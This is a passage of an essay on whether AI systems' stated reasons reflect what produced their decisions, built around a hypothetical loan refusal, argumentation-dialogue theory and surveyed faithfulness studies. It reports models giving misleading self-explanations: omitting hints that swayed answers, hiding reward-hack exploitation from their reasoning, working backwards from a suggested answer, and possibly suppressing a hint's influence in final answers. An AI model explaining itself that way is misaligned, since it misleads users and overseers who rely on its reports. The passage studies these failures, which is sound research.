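The rights in Article 22 come closest to a persuasion dialogue because they let Ana reply, but they are much less strict than the rules of such a dialogue. Article 22 does not specify how many turns she gets or require the bank to answer each of her points. An employee might read her letter about her savings and respond that the bank has reviewed the application and stands by its decision. In a persuasion dialogue, that employee would have to explain why the savings do not outweigh her short time in the job, or withdraw the refusal.

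The support claim gets the least protection. The duty to explain covers how the bank used Ana's data, and the right to contest covers the decision. Neither expressly obliges the bank to show that 8 months in a job is a good reason to refuse a loan. Ana can raise the question when she contests the decision, but whether she gets a reasoned answer depends largely on the bank's procedures.

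## What would an inquiry into the system's reasons require?

The bank's claim that Ana's 8 months in the job caused the refusal requires an inquiry, which has stricter rules than a persuasion dialogue.

### The rules of inquiry

In an inquiry, the participants draw conclusions only from premises they have established. Walton calls the strict form cumulative, meaning that once they accept a statement, it stays accepted until the inquiry closes. They search all the available evidence before closing, so that nobody has to reopen the matter. They cannot use circular arguments, because the premises must be better known than the conclusion.

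The participants also decide at the start who has to prove what, and to what standard. Here the bank has to prove that Ana's short time in the job caused the refusal. Before running any tests, it should say which results would prove this, because otherwise it could choose a standard to fit its results.

If the bank investigates thoroughly and still cannot establish why the model refused Ana, the proper outcome, according to Walton, is "not proven". The bank should tell her so rather than give the reason that sounds most likely.

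Walton treats the strict ban on retraction as one end of a spectrum and would relax it where the evidence is uncertain. For tests on a model, a sensible compromise is to enter results in the permanent record and keep interpretations provisional. For example, "The model approved the application when we changed the postcode" is a result, while "The model is biased against her district" is an interpretation that later tests might overturn. Even a result must be removed if the tester made a mistake, such as using a newer version of the model.

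### What a formal inquiry guarantees

Black and Hunter, in *An Inquiry Dialogue System* (2009), turned inquiry into a formal dialogue between two software agents. Each agent has a finite set of ranked beliefs, which are facts and if-then rules. The agents have three moves: open a dialogue, assert an argument and close. Asserting an argument adds its premises to the speaker's commitment store. There is no move for retraction, so the stores can only grow.

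In an argument inquiry, the agents combine their beliefs to build arguments that neither could build alone. In a warrant inquiry, they also look for counterarguments, and for counterarguments to those. The original argument stands only if every counterargument to it fails.

Black and Hunter give a medical example. A patient's agent knows that she has breast pain, that the pain is not cyclical and that she is pregnant. The surgeon's agent knows a rule that such pain calls for a mammogram, and a higher-ranked rule against mammograms during pregnancy. Neither agent can build an argument alone, because the patient's agent has only facts and the surgeon's has only rules. Together they build an argument for a mammogram and then a stronger one against it. The second argument defeats the first, but the first argument's premises stay in the record, so the verdict can change without anyone retracting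 a premise.

The agents follow a fixed strategy. They assert every relevant argument they can, then open a further dialogue about any rule that might help, and close only when they have nothing left to add. The dialogue must end because they have a finite number of beliefs and are not allowed to repeat a move.

Black and Hunter compare the outcome with what a single agent could work out if it held both sets of beliefs, Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂. They prove two properties of an argument inquiry:

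- It is sound, because every argument in the outcome can be built from Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂.
- It is complete, because every argument on the question that can be built from Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂ is in the outcome.

For a warrant inquiry, they prove that the dialogue produces exactly the same tree of arguments and counterarguments as the single agent would.

These guarantees concern what the agents believe, which may be false. Suppose one agent falsely believes that Ana's time in the job caused the refusal, and the other has no belief that counts against this. A sound and complete inquiry will return the false claim. More conversation between them cannot correct it, because neither has the missing information.

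The proofs also assume that the agents neither invent arguments nor hold any back. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (2024) defends this as reasonable when the participants share an aim, and adds that an inquiry should let them attack their own arguments. But a bank has an interest in the result. Black and Hunter observe that their dialogues closely resemble those in Prakken's persuasion framework, and that the main difference is whether participants choose their moves to find something out or to win. A bank that ran twenty tests and reported only the three that suited it would be engaged in persuasion. Banks should therefore log every test or give an independent reviewer access to the model.

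### The model's explanation as testimony

An investigator has to check a model's explanation of its own output, just as they would check a witness statement. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that an after-the-fact explanation comes from a separate computation, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever produced the answer. It could construct a story from the answer alone.

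Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions, each with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence made three small open models choose that option more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, the models credited the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

The computation behind the explanation may never have used the sentence about the expert, or it may have used the sentence even though the explanation doesn't mention it. Both possibilities would produce the same transcript, so reading more transcripts cannot show which is right.

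What caused the answer is a separate issue, which Eftekharizadeh settled by running every question with and without the added sentence. Ana's claim is also about cause, so the bank can test it without first finding out how the explanation came about. The bank needs to look inside the model if it also wants to know whether the system was in a position to tell her the real reason, because an explanation can name the right cause by luck.

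Black and Hunter's ranking of beliefs suggests how to use the model's testimony in an inquiry. The investigator can immediately establish only that the model gave a certain reason. The investigator can then give a low rank to the rule that a reason the model gives is probably the real one, and a high rank to test results. This lets the investigator use the testimony to decide what to test, but the testimony can never outweigh a result.

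### What each kind of evidence can show

An investigator can change the input and rerun the model, or change the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Both tests need a matched control, which is a similar change that does not involve the fact under investigation.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's explanation | Which reason to test | Whether that reason had any effect |
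| A rerun with one fact changed | Whether the fact made a difference to the decision | How the model used the fact, and what it may stand for |
| An intervention on activations | Whether some part of the model affects the output | Whether that part matters because it carries the fact |
| Either test with a matched control | How much of the effect is due to the fact itself | Effects by routes the test did not cover |

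Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used reruns on a large scale. They took up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications, made two versions of each that differed in one attribute, asked language models to approve or reject both, and counted the pairs in which the decision changed. If the attribute has no effect, changes in the two directions should be about equally common, and a statistical test can show whether any imbalance is too large to be due to chance.

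Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. In one pair of applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, and it did not cite religion in either. Someone who read only the rejection would have found its reasoning about debt sensible.

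Investigators cannot tell why a bank refused one person from an average over thousands of applications, or infer a general pattern from a pair of reruns for that person. Reruns can also mislead if an edit changes more than intended. A quality check removed 42% of the attributes that Arcuschin and colleagues had planned to test, because the edits did not isolate them well enough. Reruns can only find causes that a person or program selects for testing.

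A fact can count against an applicant without reversing the decision. When *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) compared mortgage applications with Black and white names, it therefore measured both a language model's decisions and how strongly the model leaned towards approval or denial.

Interventions on activations are harder to interpret. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the computation that produced the answer into the one that produced the explanation, which moved a measure of the explanation by 0.194. Copying activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another computation, whatever they contained, so the 0.194 shift is weak evidence that the explanation uses information about the expert.

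In another test, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern in Llama 3.2 3B's activations that almost perfectly identified which option the expert had named. Erasing it had a small but measurable effect on the start of the explanation. However, erasing a control pattern, built the same way but with the labels for the expert's choice scrambled, reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect was not specific to the expert's choice. A less demanding control, a random pattern with similar geometry, would not have shown this.

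None of the three main models passed these tests. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the edits under test were roughly three to twelve times as large as the control edits, which could explain the difference. Because the explanations might have used the expert's opinion by a route that the tests did not cover, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that this use is "not established", which is Walton's "not proven".

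### A worked example: supplying what the model said was missing

Some explanations imply a way to test them. If a model says it rejected an option because a fact was missing, an investigator can supply the fact and ask again. Rastogi (2026) did this with quiz questions in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, where the "candidates" are possible answers, each with a short profile.

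Rastogi asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two films had the director who died later. The model received profiles of six films and chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. According to its explanation, it ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because that film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then asked again under five conditions.

| Condition | Sentence added | Profile changed | Model's new choice |
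|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | None | None | Same as before |
| R1 | The director died in 2010 | The rejected film | The rejected film |
| R2 | An irrelevant sentence about football | The rejected film | Same as before |
| R3 | The director died in 2010 | A film the model had not mentioned | Same as before |
| R4 | The irrelevant sentence | The film it had not mentioned | Same as before |

The added date was not true of *The Hole in the Wall*, and did not need to be, because the model's objection was only that the profile gave no date. R0 checks whether the model repeats its choice when nothing changes, and it did in all 1,264 cases. R2 shows whether any added sentence would have had the same effect as the missing fact. R3 and R4 show whether it matters which option receives the sentence.

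In this example, the stated reason made the difference it should, but the overall results are less clear. Rastogi's main result comes from about 380 questions put to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In 25 questions, the model switched to the rejected option after getting the missing fact but not after the irrelevant sentence. In 7, it switched only after the irrelevant sentence. The odds ratio is 25/7 = 3.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.54 to 8.26. In the other 350 or so questions, the two sentences had the same result.

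Rastogi made twelve such comparisons and used a stricter significance threshold because one of the twelve could easily look significant by chance. The table gives the odds ratios, with those that met that threshold in bold.

| Comparison | Three models, four options | Three other models, four options | First three models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the rejected option (R1, R2) | **3.57** | 1.67 | 2.13 |
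| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned option (R3, R4) | 2.83 | 3.25 | **4.40** |
| Missing fact at the rejected option against the unmentioned one (R1, R3) | 1.89 | 0.83 | 2.04* |
| Irrelevant sentence at the rejected option against the unmentioned one (R2, R4) | 2.11 | 1.22 | **4.00** |

This comparison also passed, but it fails when Rastogi leaves out, without saying so, cases where the model had only ranked the rejected option lower.

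Eight of the twelve comparisons failed, including the one Rastogi designed the experiment to detect (2.83). The main result did not pass with the other three models or with six options, though those tests may have been too small to detect it. The 4.40 figure depends on one model, Mistral 7B.

The most statistically secure result, the 4.00 in the bottom row, is unrelated to the model's reason. The same irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected option than when Rastogi added it elsewhere. The rejected option is often the runner-up, so a small disturbance there may be enough to change the choice. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, an investigator could mistake this effect for proof that the model's reason was real.

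The control was also imperfect, because the missing facts usually read more naturally than the irrelevant sentences. In the third of cases where the two were most alike in naturalness, the main odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reasons caused the original choices, so the experiment, as an inquiry, leaves the causal claim "not proven".

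A simpler check, comparing the explanation with the input, gave a clearer result. About 32% of the models' specific complaints were false because the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact. An investigator can find such errors without rerunning anything.

Rastogi's experiment also shows why an inquiry must sometimes allow retraction. The software that parsed the models' replies at first recorded a rejected option as the chosen one in 17.1% of the replies that could be checked. A strict ban on retraction would have kept those errors in the record, and six comparisons would have passed instead of four.

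### Rerunning Ana's application

The reruns that exposed Ana's postcode as a factor can follow the same pattern, because the bank also explains the refusal by something missing, a full 12 months in the job. Before the reruns start, the bank agrees to drop its causal claim unless a longer time in the job reverses the refusal and an irrelevant change does not.

| Change to the application | Decision | What the result establishes |
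|---|---|---|
| None | Refused | The model repeats its decision |
| 14 months in the job instead of 8 | Refused | Supplying the missing months does not help |
| A different phone number | Refused | Not every edit reverses the decision |
| The same postcode, typed without the space | Refused | Editing that entry is not enough |
| A different postcode, with 8 months in the job | Approved | The postcode made the difference |

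These results disprove the causal claim. The model refused Ana with 14 months in the job and approved her with 8, so her short time in the job was neither necessary nor sufficient for the refusal. It may still have counted slightly against her, which the investigator could check by measuring how strongly each rerun favoured refusal.

Changing one entry at a time would not always work. If her postcode and her time in the job had each been enough for a refusal, changing either one alone would have left the refusal in place and made it look as if neither mattered. The investigator would then have had to change both together. Nothing in the explanation suggested that the postcode mattered, so an investigator who tested only the stated reason would have disproved it without finding the real one. Testing every entry is quick on a loan form but much harder when the model's input is free text, which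 has no fixed list of things to change.

The reruns do not show why the postcode mattered. The model may have learned that borrowers in Ana's area repay less often, or the postcode may stand in for income or ethnic background. To tell these apart, the bank would need paired reruns across many applicants, like those of Arcuschin and colleagues. Meanwhile, the system has to withdraw its causal claim and cite the reruns as the reason. If the bank still wants to refuse Ana a loan because of her postcode, it has to argue that the postcode is a good reason to do so.

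## Do models' stated reasons match what produced their answers?

The bank can rerun its model to test the reason it gave Ana, but most people who receive an explanation can't. They need to know how often stated reasons are the real ones. Study results vary widely with the task, the model, and what the researchers count as a faithful explanation.

### Two early results

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can leave a strong influence out of their reasoning. They added a bias to the prompt, for example by arranging the correct answers to the sample questions in a pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. The bias systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention it.

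In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the model's written reasoning instead of the question. If an answer depends on the written steps, damaging those steps should change it. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

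They also cut the reasoning short at various points and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems like this one, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without writing any steps, the model could answer 82% to 96% of the science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it probably relied on the steps where it needed them. Larger models relied on the steps less on most tasks.

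A model's written steps can accurately explain its answer even if the answer does not depend on them, because the steps might correctly describe what had already produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues therefore treated their tests as ways to rule out particular failures, not as proof of faithfulness.

Later work has mostly confirmed that no single rate applies everywhere. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models from the same family on exam questions. The larger the model, the more accurately the researchers could read its final answer from its internal state at the start of its reasoning.

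### Looking inside the model

For a few simple tasks, researchers have traced how a model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead describes the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

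The schoolbook method is a good argument that the answer is 95, and anyone who challenged the sum could check it and would have to concede. The explanation is false only as an account of how the model got the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing the calculations.

The same model sometimes explains its reasoning accurately. When it worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, the researchers also found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, inside the model. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number and the user had suggested a wrong answer, it worked backwards from that answer to produce steps that led to it. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours to analyse.

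Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a more automated test to five open models in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They had each model answer a question directly and again after written reasoning. They used a tool to split the model's internal activity into features, each standing roughly for a concept, then deleted the features active both times and measured how far the probability of the direct answer fell.

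Deleting the shared features lowered the probability, while deleting the same number of other active features had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap barely predicted how much the shared features mattered. Cases with above-average overlap were only 8% more likely than cases in general to show an above-average drop in probability. Some of the features that mattered most corresponded to concepts that the written reasoning never mentioned, so reasoning can cover the right topics and still omit part of what produced the answer.

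### Do reasoning models mention the hints they use?

Reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of steps before answering, might do better. Researchers test this by planting hints in questions, much as Eftekharizadeh did, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hints that changed the answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such hints significantly more often than other models did.

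Young reports that *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues, tested models with six kinds of hint. Hints that had influenced the answer appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek-R1's only 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not show that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

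Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The rates of acknowledging a hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The low figures from 2025 are therefore not typical of all reasoning models. However, the exact percentages depend on how acknowledgment is judged. When Young applied three judging methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

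For a user, where a model acknowledges the hint matters more than these differences between models. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained an acknowledgement, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. But a final answer is much shorter than the reasoning and leaves most of it out, so the gap alone does not establish suppression. Either way, people who see only the final answer, as Ana did with her one line on a screen, will usually not learn about the hint.

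### Reports that change with the wording

Models also describe their own condition, such as being stuck or making progress. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether such reports depend on the facts or on the surrounding language. Four models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, they rated their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

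The models could also use a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning them to a neutral baseline. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. After using it, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated", rated 5, to "cautiously optimistic", rated 3, although the task was still impossible.

A tool with a neutral description made little difference to Opus or GPT-5.1, and it lowered the ratings less than the reset tool did in all four models. The reset tool's description alone, paired with a neutral message, had about the same effect as the full version. Telling the models to ignore such language did not remove the effect in two of the four. The description invited models to use the tool when strain was high, and high ratings tend to fall back anyway, which could account for part of the drop.

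Szeider held the state of the task fixed, but the models' internal state might have changed when they read the soothing words, in which case the ratings could have been accurate reports of it. Szeider leaves this open because the ratings are unreliable evidence of progress either way. A bank whose system reports greater certainty after a step called "enhanced verification" should be equally wary, and needs to know what the step checked.

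### Explanations as predictions

A stated reason implies how the model would answer similar cases, so the bank could test Ana's by rerunning her application. Several studies from 2026 use this idea to test explanations without planting a hint or examining the model's internals.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had models write the alternative case themselves. A model first classified a text, for example by labelling a film review positive or negative. It then edited the text as little as possible to change its own verdict, and classified the edited version. The researchers counted an edit as faithful if the verdict changed.

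The study covered ten models from two families, ranging from 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters. Faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because the rate can't exceed 100%. The rise may also partly reflect writing skill. A model that can turn a glowing review into a scathing one will change the verdict of almost any competent classifier, including itself, without any special knowledge of how it reached the first verdict.

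In one comparison, the researchers asked models to name the key evidence before editing. The edits then more closely matched the passages that people had marked as important, but changed the verdict less often. Designers who add such an instruction may therefore make explanations more plausible but less faithful.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest argument that explanations are informative. They gave 18 models descriptions of people from real datasets and asked for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would leave. Five other models then predicted what each model would decide about a similar person, who differed in at most two recorded facts. They made each prediction once without seeing the model's explanation and once with it.

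The measure, called normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Here A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%. Every model's explanations improved accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

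Much of this benefit does not require self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer, the substitutes were nearly as useful. NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. The remaining advantage is small but appeared in all five families, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that models from other families lack.

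Some explanations did much worse than the averages suggest. About 5% to 15% were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next decision wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men, although anyone relying on its stated principle would have predicted that it wouldn't swerve.

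### People gain less than models do

The predictors in that study were language models, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) included 28 human participants. Each participant saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They then saw GPT-4's explanation and guessed again.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
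|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The gain in accuracy is about 15 predictions in 700 and could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is much larger. Language models doing the same task gained far more from the explanations, on average roughly 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one, so their results are a poor guide to what a customer like Ana would learn.

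The participants' notes suggest why the explanations helped so little. An explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up, but not when the follow-up changed a condition it hadn't addressed. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled participants. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant changed a correct guess to a wrong one, concluding that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

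The kind of explanation matters too. In a second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used a language model to predict how three small open models would answer another question about the same passage.

| What the predicting model saw | Gain in exact predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, found by a separate tool | 9.9 to 16.9 |
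| An explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The tool's findings, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |

Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning comes from what it reveals about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. As the bottom row shows, rewriting technical findings as one smooth sentence lost most of their value, which should concern any bank that uses a language model to make such findings readable.

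### Do these tests measure faithfulness at all?

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests are becoming less useful. Such a test works only if the hint changes the model's answer, which happens less often with better models. A model that ignores every planted hint may still misdescribe its ordinary reasons, but a hint test can't detect this. The researchers quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness.

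Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object more broadly to tests that change the input and watch the output. They argue that such tests rest on three assumptions that fail for language models:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But even one model can give different answers to the same input on different runs.
- A model treats similar inputs similarly if its reasoning is similar. But deleting a comma can change a language model's answer.
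- Each part of the input contributes separately, and some parts matter more than others. But a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. It may go on calling a review positive after the researchers have removed every word that expressed an opinion.

The first two problems need better controls, which some studies already have. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to measure how much randomness limited the results. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor could have reached an NSG of 77.8%, while the explanations achieved 35.6%, so most of the shortfall had causes other than randomness. Irrelevant edits, such as the new phone number in Ana's reruns or the football sentence in Rastogi's experiment, show how sensitive a model is to changes that should not matter.

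Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the third problem can be interpreted in two ways. If a model's explanation cites certain words as the reason for its verdict, but the model gives the same verdict without them, the explanation looks unfaithful. But the words may still have had some influence, if something else in the input was enough to produce the same verdict.

They also doubt that models can report their reasons even in principle, because a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate record of how it reached that answer. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, but it does not show that a model can report what caused a particular decision.

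Prediction tests can give an explanation credit for naming the wrong fact. This could happen in the study by Mayne and colleagues because two facts could change at once. Suppose a second applicant had been in their job for 14 months and lived in a different postcode from Ana. The explanation given to Ana would lead people to correctly predict approval, but the applicant would be approved only because of the postcode. A test that changed one fact at a time would expose the error, although it would miss cases where facts matter only in combination.

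Because the tests measure different things, they can disagree about something as basic as whether larger models are more faithful.

| Study | What it measured | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Whether the answer depends on the written steps | Less faithful on most tasks |
| *Reasoning Theater* | How early the answer is readable inside the model | Readable earlier |
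| Kalyvas and colleagues | Whether the model's own edit changes its verdict | More faithful |
| Mayne and colleagues | Whether the explanation helps predict other decisions | Better up to a modest size, then no clear trend |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether concepts shared with the reasoning drive the answer | More faithful overall within a family |

These findings are compatible, because a large model may rely less on its written steps, being able to answer without them, and still be better at describing what its decisions depend on. But when a company advertises its system's explanations as "faithful", the claim means little unless the company says which test it used.

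Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to ask whether an explanation is actionable, meaning it helps people make better decisions. They suggest treating it as an argument for a person to evaluate instead of an account of how the model reached its conclusion. This suits a doctor who wants to hear the case for a diagnosis before deciding, but it suits Ana less well because what she should do next depends on why the bank refused her. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so it is still necessary to test whether the stated reasons produced the model's answer.

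### How far a user can rely on a stated reason

How much trust an explanation deserves depends first on the task.

| What the system is explaining | Reasonable reliance on the stated reason |
|---|---|
| A calculation or logical problem that the model cannot solve without written steps | Fairly high, and the user can check the steps |
| An easy factual question | Good enough as an argument for the answer, but weak evidence of how the model reached it |
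| A decision based on a short list of facts, such as a loan form | A useful guess about similar cases, to confirm with a rerun |
| A moral judgement | Low |
| The system's own condition, such as strain or progress | Very low without outside evidence |

The low rating for moral judgements reflects the study by Mayne and colleagues, in which NSG averaged 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made highly misleading explanations more likely, while changes in race, sex or age did not. Explanations may therefore be least dependable about the facts that seem most relevant to the decision.

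The choice of model matters, but beyond the smallest models, size is a poor guide. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro still gave highly misleading explanations in 6.4% and 7.8% of cases. The range of results in Young's hint tests shows that findings for one model do not carry over to another. The newest models in these experiments date from early 2026, so a bank that uses a later one needs to test it on its own kind of decision.

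Ana's explanation is a single line that the system wrote after the decision, and both its brevity and its timing make it less reliable as an account of what caused the refusal. She can treat it as the argument the bank is prepared to make, but she needs the results of the reruns to find the cause.

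## Which dialogue rules fail when the stated reason was not the real one?

Ana can lose the argument over the bank's false causal claim even if both sides follow the rules of persuasion dialogue, as long as nobody reruns her application.

The rules were made for arguments about things like the weather or the safety of a car, so four of their features cause trouble when the argument is about why the speaker did something. They treat commitments as public, let speakers replace one reason with another, rely on questions to uncover what a speaker has left unsaid, and assume the same speaker is present throughout.

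### Winning with a false causal claim

Prakken lets each persuasion game set its own rules for who wins, but requires the winner's commitments to fit the view they defended. If the system defends a claim t and wins, t must still be among its commitments at the end. The disagreement is resolved once Ana shares the system's view of t. Neither condition depends on whether t is true. Prakken also stipulates that commitments change only through the latest move, so a test result in the bank's files affects nobody's commitments until somebody mentions it.

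This suits the trial of Prakken's guilty defendant, who publicly claims to be innocent. The court has to decide whether the defendant committed the crime, which the prosecutor can prove with fingerprints and witnesses. If the defendant instead admits hitting someone but claims to have done it out of fear, the court has to decide what the motive was, and the defendant's public statement of it may be false even if nobody can refute it. The bank's causal claim is like the claim about motive, because it concerns the workings of the system that produces it.

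Requiring speakers to believe what they claim would not solve the problem. It would forbid the defendant's plea, because the defendant knows it is false. But the bank's system may contain nothing that amounts to knowing about the postcode, so it could give the false reason without concealing anything.

Ignoring the speaker's beliefs does no harm for the output and support claims, because payslips and repayment figures can settle those claims. But if the system wins on the causal claim, that may show only that Ana ran out of objections. Prakken's option of fixing some knowledge that neither side may dispute helps somewhat. If the bank included its test results in that knowledge, the system could not win with a causal claim that contradicted them.

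### Replacing one reason with another

In one of Krabbe's examples, Wilma says that the fine skating weather is holding because the almanac announces a good skating season. Bruce replies that the almanac also announces a storm. Wilma then questions whether the almanac is reliable, drops her argument from it, and cites weather reports instead. Krabbe permits this. Wilma may have dropped the almanac only because it had become inconvenient, but her reasons for believing the weather is holding don't affect whether it is.

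The causes of the bank's refusal were fixed before Ana asked any questions. Suppose the system drops the 8 months and cites her debts instead. The new reason should be judged on its merits as an argument that the refusal was right. But as an account of what caused the refusal, it implies that the first explanation was wrong or incomplete. The first explanation was wrong if her debts alone caused the refusal, and incomplete if both factors contributed.

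The usual rules don't make the system admit this. It may keep the conclusion that the refusal was right and carry on as though nothing else had changed. The word "because" therefore needs two entries in the commitment store:

- "Ana's 8 months in the job are a good reason to refuse her."
- "Ana's 8 months in the job produced the refusal."

The system may give up the first entry and defend the refusal on other grounds. If it offers a different cause, it must explicitly retract or correct the second entry. The correction also needs evidence from a test, because the new account comes from the same source as the failed one.

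Sometimes a new reason belongs to a new decision. A loan officer might review Ana's application, disregard the model's output and refuse her because of her debts. Her debts would then be the real reason for the second refusal, but that would not make the explanation of the first one true. The bank should therefore record the second refusal as a separate decision.

### Looking for hidden reasons

Walton and Krabbe expected good questioning to make people more aware of their hidden commitments. In Krabbe's example, Olga questions whether the almanac proves anything. Peter reminds her that she has always said she trusted it completely, and she admits that she adores it. Her trust in the almanac is now an explicit commitment, and Krabbe suggests treating it as a principle, which she can't retract for the rest of the dialogue.

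This works if Olga recognises the commitment when Peter points it out and is honest enough to admit it. Ana could likewise ask the system whether it seriously denies that her postcode counted. The system might deny it and give another plausible reason, such as her debts. The experiments with planted hints show that models often fail to mention what influenced them.

Suppose instead that Ana wrongly suspects her age counted against her and presses the system until it agrees. Under Krabbe's suggestion, this false admission becomes a principle, which the system can't retract even if reruns show that her age made no difference. A model's admissions under questioning should therefore enter its store as ordinary assertions, which evidence can overturn.

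### Nine models under critical questioning

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested how well language models defend their own decisions. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer and let them respond in their own words. For each dilemma, they separated the reasoning before the verdict from the justification the model presented to the reader.

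Claude Sonnet 4.6 then identified the main argument pattern in each text, choosing from Walton's catalogue, and adapted that pattern's critical questions to the dilemma. The model under test had to answer these questions, defending its reasoning and its justification separately. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored how acceptable, relevant and sufficient the answers were, individually and as a whole. A defence failed if it got the lowest mark on any of these criteria.

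The judges also scored commitment stability, which measures whether the model kept a steady position throughout its answers. A low score did not count towards failure, since changing position can be reasonable.

| Model | Defences that failed | Commitment stability (0 to 1) | Same argument pattern in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.90 | Unknown |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.91 | 79.0% |
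| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.91 | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.86 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.91 | 79.5% |
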